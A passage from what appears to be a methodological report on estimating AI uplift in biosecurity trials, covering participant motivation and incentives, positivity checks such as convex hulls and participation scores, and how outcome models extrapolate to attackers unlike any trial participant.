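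Secrecy could raise uplift by removing other sources of help. A student who gets stuck can ask a teacher, but someone hiding a weapons project often cannot ask anyone, so an AI system is more useful to them. Hong and colleagues imposed this kind of isolation on both groups, so in this respect their estimate fits a lone attacker better than one with accomplices. Secrecy could also reduce uplift, because an attacker who fears that an AI company is watching may ask fewer or vaguer questions than a volunteer, who has no such fear.

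Each of these differences could therefore raise or lower uplift, and they may act together. Trials with paid volunteers may underestimate what a determined attacker would gain on difficult tasks and overestimate it on tasks that a patient person would eventually manage alone.

### Putting effort in place of motivation

A good reply to the dilemma is that motivation can affect the result only through what people do, because cells grow the same way whatever the person tending them intends. If effort is the part of their behavior that matters, and volunteers differ in effort, the analyst can include effort in the profile and leave motivation out. Hard-working volunteers would then represent committed attackers, and positivity could hold.

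This works only if the analyst's measure of effort captures everything about motivation that changes uplift. Hours in the laboratory don't measure secrecy or tolerance of risk, so the analyst has to measure those too or assume that they don't matter. The threat model also has to specify how much effort attackers would make, which is as much a matter of judgment as the rest of their profiles.

Positivity then applies to effort as it does to any other trait, so volunteers must work as hard as the attackers they represent. Participants in the Active Site trial could work for at most 156 hours, and few worked for much less. An attacker who would spend 1,000 hours has no counterpart in the trial, and neither does a molecular biologist with a doctorate.

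An hour's work must also change uplift by the same amount for a volunteer as for an attacker with the same other traits. Comparing hard-working volunteers with the rest is a poor test of this, because people who choose to work harder may also be more able or more interested in biology. In the trial in *Beam Model Technical Report*, one person accounted for about 85% of the combined score of everyone using Kimi K3. That person may have tried harder, known more or been lucky, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

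The most serious difficulty is that researchers usually observe effort after assigning AI access, and access can change effort. In a hypothetical trial, each group has 100 people, half of them able and half struggling. AI raises everyone's chance of success by 10 percentage points, from 40% to 50% for the able and from 0% to 10% for the struggling. The struggling people give up in the first week without AI but keep going with it.

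An analyst who wants to represent committed attackers might compare only the participants who kept going. In the AI group, all 100 people kept going, and 30 of them succeeded. In the other group, only the 50 able people kept going, and 20 of them succeeded. The success rates are 30% with AI and 40% without it, so AI appears to reduce success by 10 points, even though it raised everyone's chance of success by 10 points. Random assignment made the two groups comparable at the start, but selecting people by their later effort undid that.

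Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI had a large effect on average effort. Participants regularly rated how hard they were working. Both groups averaged 5.7 in the first week, and in the eighth the averages were 5.1 with AI and 5.4 without. The similar averages are reassuring, but they could hide individual differences if AI encouraged some people and made others complacent. The ratings also depend on difficulty as well as commitment, so someone who finds the work easier with AI may report less effort for the same number of hours.

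The analyst wants the uplift for people who would work hard with or without AI. In the invented trial these are the able half, and their uplift is 10 points. Statisticians call estimating an effect within such a group principal stratification. Its weakness is that nobody can observe how the same person would behave both with and without AI. In the AI group, able and struggling participants all keep going, so the analyst needs further assumptions to tell them apart.

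Measuring commitment before assigning AI access avoids this problem. Hong and colleagues gave participants baseline questionnaires on their confidence that they could reach their goals and how high they set their personal standards. But participants completed these at the fifth session, after assignment, and the study did not test whether either trait changed the effect of AI. Future organisers could ask every applicant to work on a tedious task without AI and record how long each one keeps trying. AI access could not affect the results, but the task would still only measure persistence at harmless, paid work.

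### What payment can imitate

Since trials cannot recruit attackers, Paskov and colleagues conclude that uplift estimates depend on how well the design, incentives and task framing reproduce the relevant behaviour. An interviewee working on a cybersecurity study with "proxy attackers" said of an unrealistic task, "who cares about the uplift that's given?"

Active Site offered participants a bonus "upon completion of the protocol", which could mean finishing the laboratory work or staying until the end of the study. A bonus for staying would encourage attendance but not reward extra effort. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, most of the people doing written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no reward for good results. The researchers saw this as an advantage because those participants had little reason to cheat.

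Paskov and colleagues note that rewards meant to imitate an attacker's motivation also tempt participants without AI access to use it secretly. If a tenth of them cheated and gained as much as the AI group, the trial would measure only nine tenths of the true uplift. In the Active Site trial, four of the 76 people in the internet-only group admitted to using AI at least once, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. A larger bonus might have led more people to cheat and fewer to admit it.

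*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* suggests that paying volunteers could simulate a malicious actor's motivation, but warns that it may attract people who care mainly about the money and so approach the experiment differently. Ethical rules also limit the amount, because a payment large enough to make people ignore their own interests would be coercive.

In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 studies of online workers making decisions with AI. They found that researchers often used bonuses to make a decision feel important, but money could then replace the stakes of the decision as the main motive. Most researchers did not explain how they chose the amount. Uplift trials last much longer than a typical online task, so these findings may not transfer directly. But if a trial report omits the size and terms of its bonus, readers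 cannot judge how much reason participants had to try hard.

Hourly pay can keep volunteers coming to the laboratory for weeks, and a bonus for success can make them care about the result. These incentives partly imitate an attacker's hours and persistence, but they cannot reproduce the fear of arrest, the need to hide the work from friends or the willingness to continue for a year with no reward in sight. Volunteers are also tied to the task the organisers chose, while an attacker who gets stuck can change the plan. One of the experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one route to harm does not rule out uplift on the routes a study left out.

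Organisers could learn more about commitment by randomly assigning the size of the bonus as well as AI access. Vaccaro and colleagues already recommend deliberately varying conditions that might increase uplift, such as training and repeated practice with the AI, and organisers could vary pay in the same way. Random assignment would let analysts compare bonus levels without relying on effort observed later. The trial would have to be large, because detecting a difference in uplift between two bonus levels takes about four times as many participants as detecting an overall uplift of the same size. If a large bonus made people work much harder but barely changed uplift, analysts would have some support for leaving commitment out of the profile, at least up to the level of effort that the bonus produced.

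## How to detect missing profiles

After an analyst chooses the traits that make up a profile, several checks can help find the attackers a trial does not cover. Some need only the trial's rules, while others need every participant's record. None of them tests whether the traits were well chosen. The checks are useful only if the traits exclude the intention to cause harm, since otherwise every attacker would count as missing.

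### Reading the rules and counting the cells

The analyst first checks each attacker profile against the trial's eligibility rules, then adds up the shares of attackers who could not have enrolled. The total is a minimum for p, the share of attackers whose profiles are missing from the trial. Under Active Site's rules, someone with three months' practice in growing mammalian cells could not have enrolled. If 30% of the modelled attackers have that much practice, p is at least 0.3, regardless of who enrolled.

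Eligibility rules only partly determine who ends up in a trial. Tipton and Olsen (2022), in a guide to generalizing from experiments in schools, recommend recording who declined to take part and why. In their worked example, researchers approached 120 schools, of which 10 were ineligible, 70 declined and 40 took part. The most common reason for declining was a recent change of leadership, which no eligibility rule mentions. Organisers of an uplift trial can't list everyone who ignored an advertisement, but they could compare the people who enrolled with those who asked about the trial and then withdrew.

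The second check needs each participant's traits. The analyst sorts participants and attackers into cells, one for each combination of traits, and p is the share of attackers in cells with no participants. The analyst should count participants with and without AI separately.

Analysts outside the trial team may have access only to published tables that cover one trait at a time. In the Active Site trial, 22 participants had finished a degree and about 24 scored above 10 on the survey of laboratory experience. Anywhere from 0 to 22 participants could fit both descriptions, so these figures don't show whether the trial included any graduates with that much experience.

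Ten yes-or-no traits make 2^10 = 1,024 cells, so even with full records, 153 people can fill at most 15% of them. At most 76 cells, or 7%, could contain both a person with AI access and a person without it. The share of attackers who are missing could differ from the share of cells that are empty, because attackers will not be spread evenly. But p will be large unless the participants happen to cluster in the same cells as the attackers.

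An analyst can remove empty cells by merging them with full ones, for instance by recording laboratory experience only as "some" or "none". Tipton and Olsen warn that this assumes the effect is the same in both cells, which can't be tested. Merging is safe for traits that don't change uplift, but the Active Site trial's tests for effect modifiers were too imprecise to identify such traits.

### Reducing the traits to one score

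A participation score gets around the shortage of people per cell by reducing all the traits to one number. The analyst puts the participants and the modelled attackers in a single file and fits an equation that predicts which of the two each person is. Tipton (2020) gives the usual form, a logistic regression:

log(score / (1 − score)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ.

The x's are the traits, and the software chooses the b's to fit the data. The analyst then draws one histogram of the participants' scores and another of the attackers', and looks for attackers who score lower than every participant.

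The table applies this to the invented trial described earlier. The trial's novices included a few extremists, but a university department's vetting kept extremists out of the partly skilled group. The table covers 100 participants and 100 modelled attackers.

| Profile | Participants | Attackers | Score from the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, ordinary motivation | 60 | 10 | 88% |
| Novice, extremist | 10 | 50 | 14% |
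| Partly skilled, ordinary motivation | 30 | 10 | 71% |
| Partly skilled, extremist | 0 | 30 | 5% |

No participant scores below 14%, so the 30 attackers who score 5% appear as a separate bar in the histogram. A common rule keeps only members of the target population whose scores fall between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the participants' scores. Here, that rule would correctly remove the 30 attackers.

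*Who Are We Missing?* (Parikh, Ross and colleagues, 2024) criticises this kind of rule because it is not tied to the effect the analyst wants to estimate and its result may depend heavily on the choice of equation. The score also doesn't reflect whether a trait affects uplift. If a trial has few people over 50, older attackers get low scores even if age doesn't affect uplift.

Different kinds of people can also have the same score. Suppose a trial enrolled few people with laboratory experience and few with full-time jobs. An experienced attacker without a job might score the same as an employed novice. If the trial included some employed novices, the histogram would make the experienced attacker look covered too.

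Tipton's generalizability index condenses the two histograms into a number between 0 and 1. For each bar, the analyst multiplies the share of participants by the share of attackers and takes the square root, then adds up the results. Identical histograms give 1, and histograms that never overlap give 0. For the invented trial the index is

√(0.6 × 0.1) + √(0.1 × 0.5) + √(0.3 × 0.1) + √(0 × 0.3) = 0.64.

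For studies of about 40 schools, Tipton and Olsen treat an index value above 0.90 as roughly what a random sample would achieve, and a value below 0.50 as too low to support conclusions about the target population. They recommend reweighting for values in between, such as the 0.82 in their worked example. The invented trial's value is also in this range, but reweighting cannot help with the 30% of attackers who have no counterpart in the trial.

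A trial can have a high index and still miss many attackers. If it misses a share p of the attackers and matches the mix of the rest perfectly, the index is √(1 − p). A value of 0.90 can therefore mean that 19% of attackers are missing, and a value of 0.50 that 75% are. Tipton and Olsen's upper threshold rises with the size of the study, reaching 0.97 for 120 schools compared on 20 traits, but that still allows about 6% to be missing. They also advise treating the index as an upper limit on how similar the two groups are in unmeasured traits.

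### Measuring distance from the participants

Two other checks use the traits directly and need no equation. The convex hull test treats each participant's profile as a point in a space with one dimension per trait. The hull is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the points. With one trait, it is the range from the lowest value to the highest, and with two, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Predicting an outcome for a profile inside the hull is interpolation, and predicting one for a profile outside it is extrapolation.

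For example, suppose three participants have scores out of 10 for laboratory skill and for skill with AI: (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10). A profile is inside the hull if it is a weighted average of theirs, with no negative weights. An attacker at (3, 3) is inside, because weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give that profile. An attacker at (8, 8) is outside, because the two scores in any such average add up to at most 10, and this attacker's add up to 16. Checking each trait separately would miss this, since 8 is within the trial's range for both.

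Finding the full hull takes far too long when there are many traits. King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, showed how to test in seconds whether a profile is inside the hull, without finding the hull. They tried the test on 5,814 records, each describing one country in one year, that political scientists had used to study the effects of democracy. In each record, they switched full democracy to autocracy or the reverse and left the other traits unchanged. Only 28.4% of the altered records were inside the hull of the real data. Poland as an autocracy in 1990 was inside, because the data included similar autocracies, while Canada as an autocracy in 1996 was outside.

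An analyst estimating uplift should run the test twice, once against the participants with AI access and once against those without it. If every trait is yes-or-no, the test gives the same result as counting cells, because a profile is inside the hull only when some participant has exactly that combination of traits.

A profile can also be inside the hull and still be far from everyone in the trial. In the example with three participants, nobody has skills close to (3, 3). King and Zeng therefore recommend also measuring the Gower distance, which is the average difference between two profiles after dividing each trait by its range in the data:

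distance = (1/K) × Σ |aₖ − bₖ| / rₖ.

Here K is the number of traits, aₖ and bₖ are the two people's values for trait k, and rₖ is the range of that trait. The attacker at (3, 3) is (3/10 + 3/10) / 2 = 0.3 away from the participant at (0, 0), and 0.5 away from each of the other two. The attacker at (8, 8) is at least 0.5 away from every participant.

The analyst then reports the share of participants near each attacker. As a rule of thumb, King and Zeng count someone as near if the distance is less than the data's "geometric variability", roughly the average distance between pairs of people. In the democracy data, this threshold was about 0.1. About a quarter of the records were that close to Hungary as a democracy in 1989, and almost none were that close to Saudi Arabia as a democracy in 1996.

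The Gower distance gives every trait equal weight. An attacker who matches a participant on nine yes-or-no traits and differs on the tenth is only 0.1 away, even if the tenth is laboratory training and determines most of the uplift. Adding irrelevant traits on which everybody is similar makes such an attacker look even closer.

### Why distance matters, and whether the tests are too strict

King and Zeng also proved that predictions can depend more on the choice of equation as profiles get further from the data. Take two equations, g₁ and g₂, that predict the same success rate at the centre of the data, X*. Assume that neither is infinitely steep, so that moving one unit away changes the first prediction by at most L₁ and the second by at most L₂. The predictions for a profile x differ most if one equation rises as steeply as it can while the other falls as steeply as it can. Therefore

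|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × (distance from x to X*).

If each prediction can change by up to 2 percentage points per week of laboratory practice, two equations that agree at the centre can differ by up to 4 points one week away from it and up to 40 points ten weeks away. They may still agree that far from the centre, but the trial has no data there to show which equation is right, or whether 2 points per week is still the limit. The usual confidence interval doesn't include this uncertainty, because it is calculated as if the chosen equation were correct.

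*Detecting Model Dependence in Statistical Inference* (King and Zeng, 2007) describes a case where this mattered. A study of 122 civil wars had estimated how United Nations peacekeeping affects the chance of a lasting peace. On average, only 1.3% of the data were near each hypothetical case the estimate relied on. In the original equation, peacekeeping helped most after short wars. When King and Zeng let its effect vary with the length of the war, the new equation fitted the data about as well, but peacekeeping now helped most after wars of about ten years and had no significant effect after short ones.

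Nicholas Sambanis, who co-wrote the study, later objected that the tests are too conservative (Sambanis and Michaelides, 2008, *A Comment on Diagnostic Tools for Counterfactual Inference*). The paper proposed calling a prediction an extrapolation only if it concerns a case that could not occur in the population the data came from. Its simulations drew both groups from the same population, as a randomised experiment does, yet many cases still fell outside the hull, especially when the samples were small and had many traits.

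King and Zeng's (2009) reply, *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, considers a trait observed only at the values 0, 1 and 3. If the analyst assumes a Poisson distribution, which allows any whole number from zero upwards, a prediction at 200 would not count as extrapolation. Under a normal distribution, which has no limits, no prediction would count as extrapolation. The paper also reruns the simulations and finds that the average distance to the nearest match grows with smaller samples and more traits, so more cases should fail the test. Dividing ten traits into ten levels each makes ten billion cells, and a thousand observations leave nearly all of them empty.

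King and Zeng accept that the population-based definition can be reasonable for a researcher who is sure of the population, the equation and whether the equation still holds for the new case. They had already shown that small samples don't necessarily fail the hull test. With a random sample of 122 people from a real experiment, 78.7% of the hypothetical cases were inside the hull, and with a sample of 22 people, half were.

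The two definitions classify structural gaps the same way but differ on chance gaps, such as the historian with a doctorate who is missing from the Active Site trial. Even though that gap arose by chance, an analyst predicting the historian's uplift has no such participant to learn from, so King and Zeng's definition is more useful for judging an estimate from a finished trial. Sambanis and Michaelides's definition is closer to positivity and more relevant to whether a larger trial would help.

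### Describing the missing people in words

Low scores and long distances show that attackers are missing, but not who they are. Parikh and colleagues developed a method that describes poorly represented groups with short rules, such as "over 50 and no previous treatment". It needs the participants' traits and results, and the traits of the target population. The software searches for a decision tree (a sequence of simple questions about traits) that sets some people aside and makes the estimated effect for the rest as precise as possible. Because several trees may do almost equally well, the method returns a set of them.

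The search accounts for how much the effect varies as well as how few participants there are. A profile adds most to the uncertainty when it is rare in the trial and its effect is far from the average. A rare profile with an average effect adds less. The participation score cannot distinguish these cases because it doesn't use the trial's results.

In *Who Are We Missing?*, Parikh and colleagues applied the method to START, a trial that compared methadone and buprenorphine as treatments for opioid addiction. They wanted to find which patients in ordinary American treatment programmes START represented poorly. According to *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference* (2025), one such group is Hispanic women with a history of using amphetamines and benzodiazepines. The organisers of another trial could use a description like that to change where they recruit.

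The method assumes that everyone in the target population had some chance of enrolling, so it cannot find structural gaps. It measures uncertainty from participants' results, and a profile with no participants has no results. The analyst therefore has to remove excluded profiles by hand before using the method. Uplift trials may also have too few successes for the search to work well, as on the harder tasks in the Active Site trial.

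### Dividing the target population into three groups

Lu and Basu (2024), in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population*, combine several of these checks. They divide the target population into three groups:

- **Unrepresented** people could not have been in the trial because its rules excluded them. Their score is exactly zero, so the analyst takes it from the rules instead of estimating it.
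- **Under-represented** people could have taken part, but their scores are so low that weighted estimates for them are imprecise.
- **Well-represented** people are everyone else, and reweighting can estimate the effect for them.

Lu and Basu also used START, which randomly assigned 1,271 people to methadone or buprenorphine. About 74% of those on methadone completed treatment, compared with 46% of those on buprenorphine. The target population was the 166,270 people in a national dataset of 2021 admissions who received medication for opioid addiction.

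| Group | People | Share | Who they were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepresented | 3,071 | 2% | Under 18 or pregnant |
| Under-represented | 13,487 | 8% | Included 4,456 Black people aged 55 to 64 who neither injected drugs nor depended on other drugs |
| Well represented | 149,712 | 90% | Everyone else |

Among the well-represented people, Lu and Basu estimate that methadone raises the completion rate by 24.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 18.3 to 31.1. To estimate the effect for the whole population, they assume that the effect in each of the other groups is some multiple of this. With k₁ and k₂ as the multipliers for the unrepresented and under-represented groups, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ as the shares of the three groups, the average effect is

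(k₁p₁ + k₂p₂ + p₃) × 24.9.

If both multipliers are 1, all three groups have the same average effect. Lu and Basu varied the multipliers from −4 to 4. When both are −4, methadone harms the other two groups four times as much as it helps the well-represented group, but the overall average is still (0.9 − 0.4) × 24.9, or about 12 points in methadone's favour. The estimate remained statistically significant.

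They also tried multiplying a prediction instead. They predicted the effect for people under 18 from patients aged 18 to 20, and the effect for pregnant women from other patients. The predictions were 38.7 points for the unrepresented and 22.5 for the under-represented. The conclusion again held across the whole range of multipliers.

START's conclusion survived mainly because so few people were missing. If the two groups share a multiplier k and together make up a share p of the population, the average is (1 − p + kp) times the well-represented group's effect. It reaches zero when

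k = −(1 − p) / p.

| Missing share p | Multiplier that makes the average zero | Average if k = −4 | Average if k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −9 | 0.5 times the covered effect | 1.3 times |
| 20% | −4 | 0 | 1.6 times |
| 30% | −2.3 | −0.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 60% | −0.67 | −2 times | 2.8 times |

With 10% missing, no possible effect in the missing groups could have reversed the conclusion. The average would reach zero only at a multiplier of −9, which is impossible because a multiplier of −4 already means that methadone lowers their completion rate by almost 100 points. With 60% missing, the average would reach zero if methadone lowered the missing people's completion rate by about 17 points. For attackers, the multiplier of 4 is more worrying. If 60% are missing and gain four times as much from AI as the covered attackers, the overall uplift is nearly three times the covered attackers'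 uplift.

Lu and Basu found the 2% by applying the trial's rules, but they chose the boundary between the other two groups so that 90% of the population would count as well represented. If they had chosen 80%, the missing share would have been 20%, and a multiplier of −4 would have brought the average to zero, assuming the effect in the well-represented 80% stayed at 24.9 points.

Multipliers also work badly when the covered group's effect is close to zero. On the Active Site trial's core sequence, the estimated uplift was −1 percentage point. Multiplying that by 4 gives −4 points, and no plausible multiplier would turn it into the 20-point increase in the chance of success that AI might give a partly skilled attacker.

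### Checks on attackers whom nobody has sampled

Lu and Basu could compare START with records of real patients. For attackers, the checks can only compare the trial with a threat model, so a precise value of p is no more reliable than the guesses behind it.

Threat models often describe traits separately, which leaves open how often they occur together. In the invented example, 40% of attackers are partly skilled and 80% are extremists, so anywhere from 20% to 40% could be both. The example sets this figure at 30%, but an analyst who knew only the separate shares could not tell whether p was 0.2 or 0.4. It would be more honest to run the checks on several versions of the threat model and report the range.

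Participation scores also depend on how many attackers the analyst puts in the file. The invented trial has 10 extremist novices. If the analyst models 100 attackers, 50 of whom are extremist novices, trial participants make up 17% of the people with that profile. With 1,000 modelled attackers in the same proportions, the figure falls to 2%, although neither the trial nor the threat model has changed. A fixed cut-off, such as excluding everyone who scores below 5%, is therefore arbitrary. Cut-offs based on percentiles largely avoid this problem.

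A smooth equation can also give a positive score to someone who could never have taken part. In the table for the invented trial, partly skilled extremists score 5%. The equation has separate terms for skill and motivation, and the trial includes some partly skilled participants and some extremists, so the equation predicts that a few people will be both. Vetting would keep such people out of a trial of any size. But because a score of 5% implies one or two of them in a trial of 100, an analyst might conclude that they were missing by chance and that a larger trial would include some.

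Lu and Basu's approach prevents this error when the analyst knows about the exclusion, because the analyst sets those scores to zero and fits the equation only to the remaining people. But in the invented trial, the university department did the vetting, so the trial's own eligibility rules might not mention the exclusion. To learn about it, the analyst would have to ask the organisers how each group of participants came to apply.

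## Predicting uplift beyond the data with outcome models

Weighting cannot help with attackers unlike any trial participant, so an analyst may turn to an outcome model, a fitted equation that predicts a person's chance of success from their traits and whether they have AI access. The model can predict outcomes for any profile, including profiles that no participant had. Those predictions are extrapolations, so they depend on the form of the equation as well as the trial's data.

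### From participants to attackers

The method has three steps:

1. Fit the equation to the participants' results. Write m(1, x) for the predicted chance of success of a person with profile x who has AI access, and m(0, x) for the same person without it.
2. Calculate both predictions for every modelled attacker.
3. Subtract one from the other for each attacker and average the differences over all N attackers:

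(1/N) × Σ [m(1, xᵢ) − m(0, xᵢ)].

The invented trial from earlier gave an uplift of 5 points for novices with ordinary motivation, 10 for extremist novices and 15 for partly skilled people with ordinary motivation, and it had no partly skilled extremists. Suppose the analyst's equation lets each trait add a fixed number of points:

uplift = 5 + 5 × (extremist) + 10 × (partly skilled).

This equation fits all three observed groups exactly and predicts an uplift of 20 points for partly skilled extremists, the missing group, which makes the average for all attackers 13 points. But an equation in which extremism doubles uplift and partial skill triples it fits the observed groups just as well, so the participants' results don't favour either one. The second equation predicts 30 points for partly skilled extremists and an average of 16.

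*Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) simulates the same problem for a trait measured on a continuous scale. The simulated study of HIV treatment enrolled nobody who scored above 300 on one trait. Based on the distribution the paper gives, about 49% of the target population scored above 300. In one scenario, the straight-line relationship between the trait and the outcome continued above 300, while in the other it changed at that point, so extrapolating the line gave wrong predictions. The two scenarios differed only above 300, so an analyst could not tell from the study's data which one applied.

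### One result on several scales

The cell-growing task in the Active Site trial shows how much the form of the equation can matter. In that task, 53 of 77 participants with AI succeeded (68.8%), compared with 42 of 76 without it (55.3%). To illustrate the method, the rest of this example uses a hypothetical attacker with enough practice to succeed 80% of the time without AI. The results are not estimates for any real or modelled attacker.

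An analyst could summarise the trial's result in at least three ways and assume that the chosen summary is the same for everybody:

- The risk ratio is 68.8 / 55.3, or about 1.25. Multiplying 80% by it gives 99.6%, a gain of 20 points.
- The risk difference is 13.6 points. Adding it to 80% gives 93.6%, a gain of 14 points.
- The odds ratio is 1.79, because the odds of success were 53/24 with AI and 42/34 without. The attacker's odds rise from 4 to 7.15, which is a chance of 87.7% and a gain of 8 points.

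All three models fit the trial perfectly and predict the same uplift for its average participant. Their predictions differ for anyone whose chance of success without AI is higher or lower than that participant's.

| Chance without AI | Gain with constant risk ratio | Gain with constant risk difference | Gain with constant odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 points | 14 points | 7 points |
| 55% (as in the trial) | 14 points | 14 points | 14 points |
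| 80% | 20 points | 14 points | 8 points |
| 90% | Impossible (112% success) | Impossible (104% success) | 4 points |

The predicted gain also depends on whether the trial's proportional change is applied to the success rate or the failure rate. In the trial, AI cut the failure rate from 44.7% to 31.2%, or by about 30%. If it cut an attacker's 20% failure rate in the same proportion, the attacker's success rate would rise by 6 points, compared with about 20 points if the success rate were scaled instead.

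An effect that is the same for everyone on one scale can vary between people on another, as *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures* (2025) points out. *Reframing Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons as a Transportability Problem* (2026) adds that whether an effect can be carried over directly to another population depends on how the scale on which traits modify the effect corresponds to the scale used to report it. Assuming that AI helps everyone equally is therefore not a neutral starting point until the analyst names a scale.

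Statisticians disagree about which scale to prefer. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* notes that doctors often multiply a patient's risk by a drug's risk ratio, but that some researchers find a constant odds ratio more plausible when the outcome is common. It adds that perhaps no measure carries over reliably. Odds ratios are practical because they never predict a chance above 100%, but they can still vary between groups.

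Testing for constancy is not much help either. Surveys of medical trials find that tests reject a constant risk difference more often than a constant odds ratio. *The Differential Geometry of Homogeneity Spaces Across Effect Scales* (2015) found that this is partly due to geometry, since the set of possible results that pass the test is smallest for the risk difference and largest for the odds ratio. Passing the test is therefore weaker evidence of constancy for an odds ratio than for a risk difference.

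Applying a trial's overall odds ratio to one attacker can underestimate the uplift, even if AI multiplies everyone's odds of success by the same amount. Suppose half the participants have a 20% chance of success without AI and half have an 80% chance, and AI triples everyone's odds. Their chances rise to 43% and 92%, so the overall rate goes from 50% to 68%, which is an odds ratio of 2.1 rather than 3. *Transportability of model-based estimands in evidence synthesis* (2022) explains that the overall odds ratio depends on every trait that predicts success, even traits that don't modify the effect. If participants' abilities varied widely, the trial's 1.79 is lower than the odds ratio for each individual, and the estimated gain of 8 points for the hypothetical attacker is too low even if that individual odds ratio is the same for everyone.

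### An interaction that the trial cannot estimate

A logistic regression can also allow AI's effect to differ between skilled and unskilled people. It works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds of success = b₀ + b₁ × AI + b₂ × skill + b₃ × AI × skill.

Here AI is 1 for people with access and 0 for people without it, and skill is 1 for the hypothetical attacker and 0 for every participant. The trial's rates give b₀ = 0.21 and b₁ = 0.58, the logarithm of 1.79. If we assume that the attacker succeeds 80% of the time without AI, b₂ is 1.17. The interaction coefficient, b₃, measures how much skill changes the effect of AI.

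The trial data provide no information about b₃ because skill is 0 for all 153 participants. The last two terms are therefore zero in every prediction for them, and any value of b₃ fits their results equally well. Most analysts would leave out the b₃ term, which is the same as setting b₃ to zero.

| Interaction b₃ | AI's odds ratio for the attacker | Chance with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.66 | 72% | −8 points |
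| 0 | 1.79 | 88% | 8 points |
| +1 | 4.86 | 95% | 15 points |

When b₃ is −1, AI makes the attacker worse off, which could happen if a competent person replaced a sound method with a mistaken one from a chatbot. The possible gain is smaller than the possible loss, because someone who already succeeds 80% of the time can gain at most 20 percentage points.

Values of this size are plausible. The trial's imprecise test of laboratory experience gave a central estimate that would reach −1 for somebody 2.6 standard deviations more experienced than the average participant. The upper end of its 95% interval would reach +1 at a little over three standard deviations. Adding more novices to the trial would not narrow that range, though outside knowledge might.

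### How different models behave outside the data

An analyst can use models other than logistic regression. These may fit the participants' data about as well, but each extrapolates differently to attackers unlike the participants.

**Logistic regression** extends straight lines on the log-odds scale. If it has no interaction term, one odds ratio applies to everybody, and the largest gain that any attacker could have is

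(√OR − 1) / (√OR + 1).

With an odds ratio of 1.79, the largest possible uplift is 14.4 percentage points, for someone who succeeds 43% of the time without AI. The average uplift for any population of attackers therefore can't exceed 14.4 points, however the threat model describes them. This limit comes from the model's equation, since the trial observed no skilled people, whose uplift might have exceeded it.

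Adding an interaction between AI access and measured experience removes the ceiling but can produce stranger results. In the cell-growing data, Hong and colleagues estimate that each standard deviation of experience multiplied the odds of success by 1.21 without AI and by 0.82 with it, though neither figure was close to statistical significance. A model that extended both trends would predict that AI doesn't help someone about 1.5 standard deviations above average and harms the chances of anyone more experienced. At three standard deviations, it would predict that AI lowers the chance of success from about 69% to 55%.

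A **regression tree** splits participants into groups using yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have more than five days' practice, and predicts a person's result from the average in the matching group. A technician with ten years' practice falls into the same group as a participant with nearly two weeks, so the tree predicts the same uplift for both. The tree's predictions are therefore flat beyond the edge of the data, as are those of random forests, which average many trees. A tree also can't split on a trait that all the participants share, so its predictions ignore whether an attacker has that trait.

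**Gaussian processes** assume that people with similar profiles have similar results, and that the similarity fades with distance. Far from the data, the prediction returns to whatever average the analyst assumed beforehand, and the interval around it widens. In a common version, the correlation between the uplifts of two people whose practice differs by d weeks is

ρ = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²),

where ℓ, the length scale, sets how quickly the similarity fades. Suppose an analyst knew that uplift was exactly 14 points at two weeks' practice, and assumed beforehand that uplift averages zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. At ten weeks' practice, the predicted uplift is 14ρ, and its standard deviation is 10√(1 − ρ²).

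| Length scale ℓ | Predicted uplift at ten weeks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0 points | −20 to 20 |
| 4 weeks | 2 points | −18 to 21 |
| 8 weeks | 8 points | −7 to 24 |

The wide intervals are better than a flat line with a narrow margin of error, but their width comes mostly from the assumed 10 points. Data from participants with at most two weeks' practice can reveal little about whether ℓ is four weeks or eight. If the model started from an average of 14 points instead of zero, all three predictions would be 14.

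An analyst has a reason to use a tree if they believe that a few more weeks of practice make no difference to uplift, and to use logistic regression if they believe that the trend continues. An analyst who picks a model because it is the software's default makes one of these assumptions without meaning to.

### Why a single model's interval is too narrow

The usual 95% interval takes the chosen equation as given, so it reflects only the chance differences between one group of participants and another.

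For the cell-growing task, the counts give an interval for the odds ratio of about 0.92 to 3.46. If the odds ratio is constant, the hypothetical attacker's gain is between −1 and 13 points. Hong and colleagues report an interval about twice as wide for their own participants, from −2 to 28 points. The model's estimate thus appears more precise for a skilled attacker, a type absent from the trial, than for the people who took part. This is because a change in the odds ratio moves the success rate less when that rate is already high, and because the calculation treats both the 80% baseline and the absence of an interaction as known.

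A larger trial makes the problem worse. With a hundred times as many novices and the same success rates, the interval for the attacker's gain would shrink to 7.0–8.4 points. The interaction would be as unknown as before, and values of −1 and +1 would still give gains of −8 and 15 points.

A Bayesian analysis can include the interaction by giving it a prior, a probability distribution that represents belief before seeing the data. Suppose b₃ has a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation 1, independent of the other terms. The trial doesn't update this prior. The attacker's interval becomes −33 to 18 points, and even with unlimited novices it would still be −30 to 18.

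Cross-validation can't show which model predicts best for skilled attackers either. It tests each model on results left out of the fitting. When Hong and colleagues used it to compare four models, the two that gave each participant their own level of ability did much better than the two that didn't. That is good evidence about which model suits novices, but the left-out results also came from novices. King and Zeng's distance theorem shows that models that fit the data equally well can disagree more about attackers who are further from that data.

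Fitting several kinds of model and reporting the spread of their predictions is better than relying on one, but the spread covers only the assumptions the analyst thought to vary. Five models may agree closely because they all leave out the same interaction.

### A biology trial in which experts never had AI

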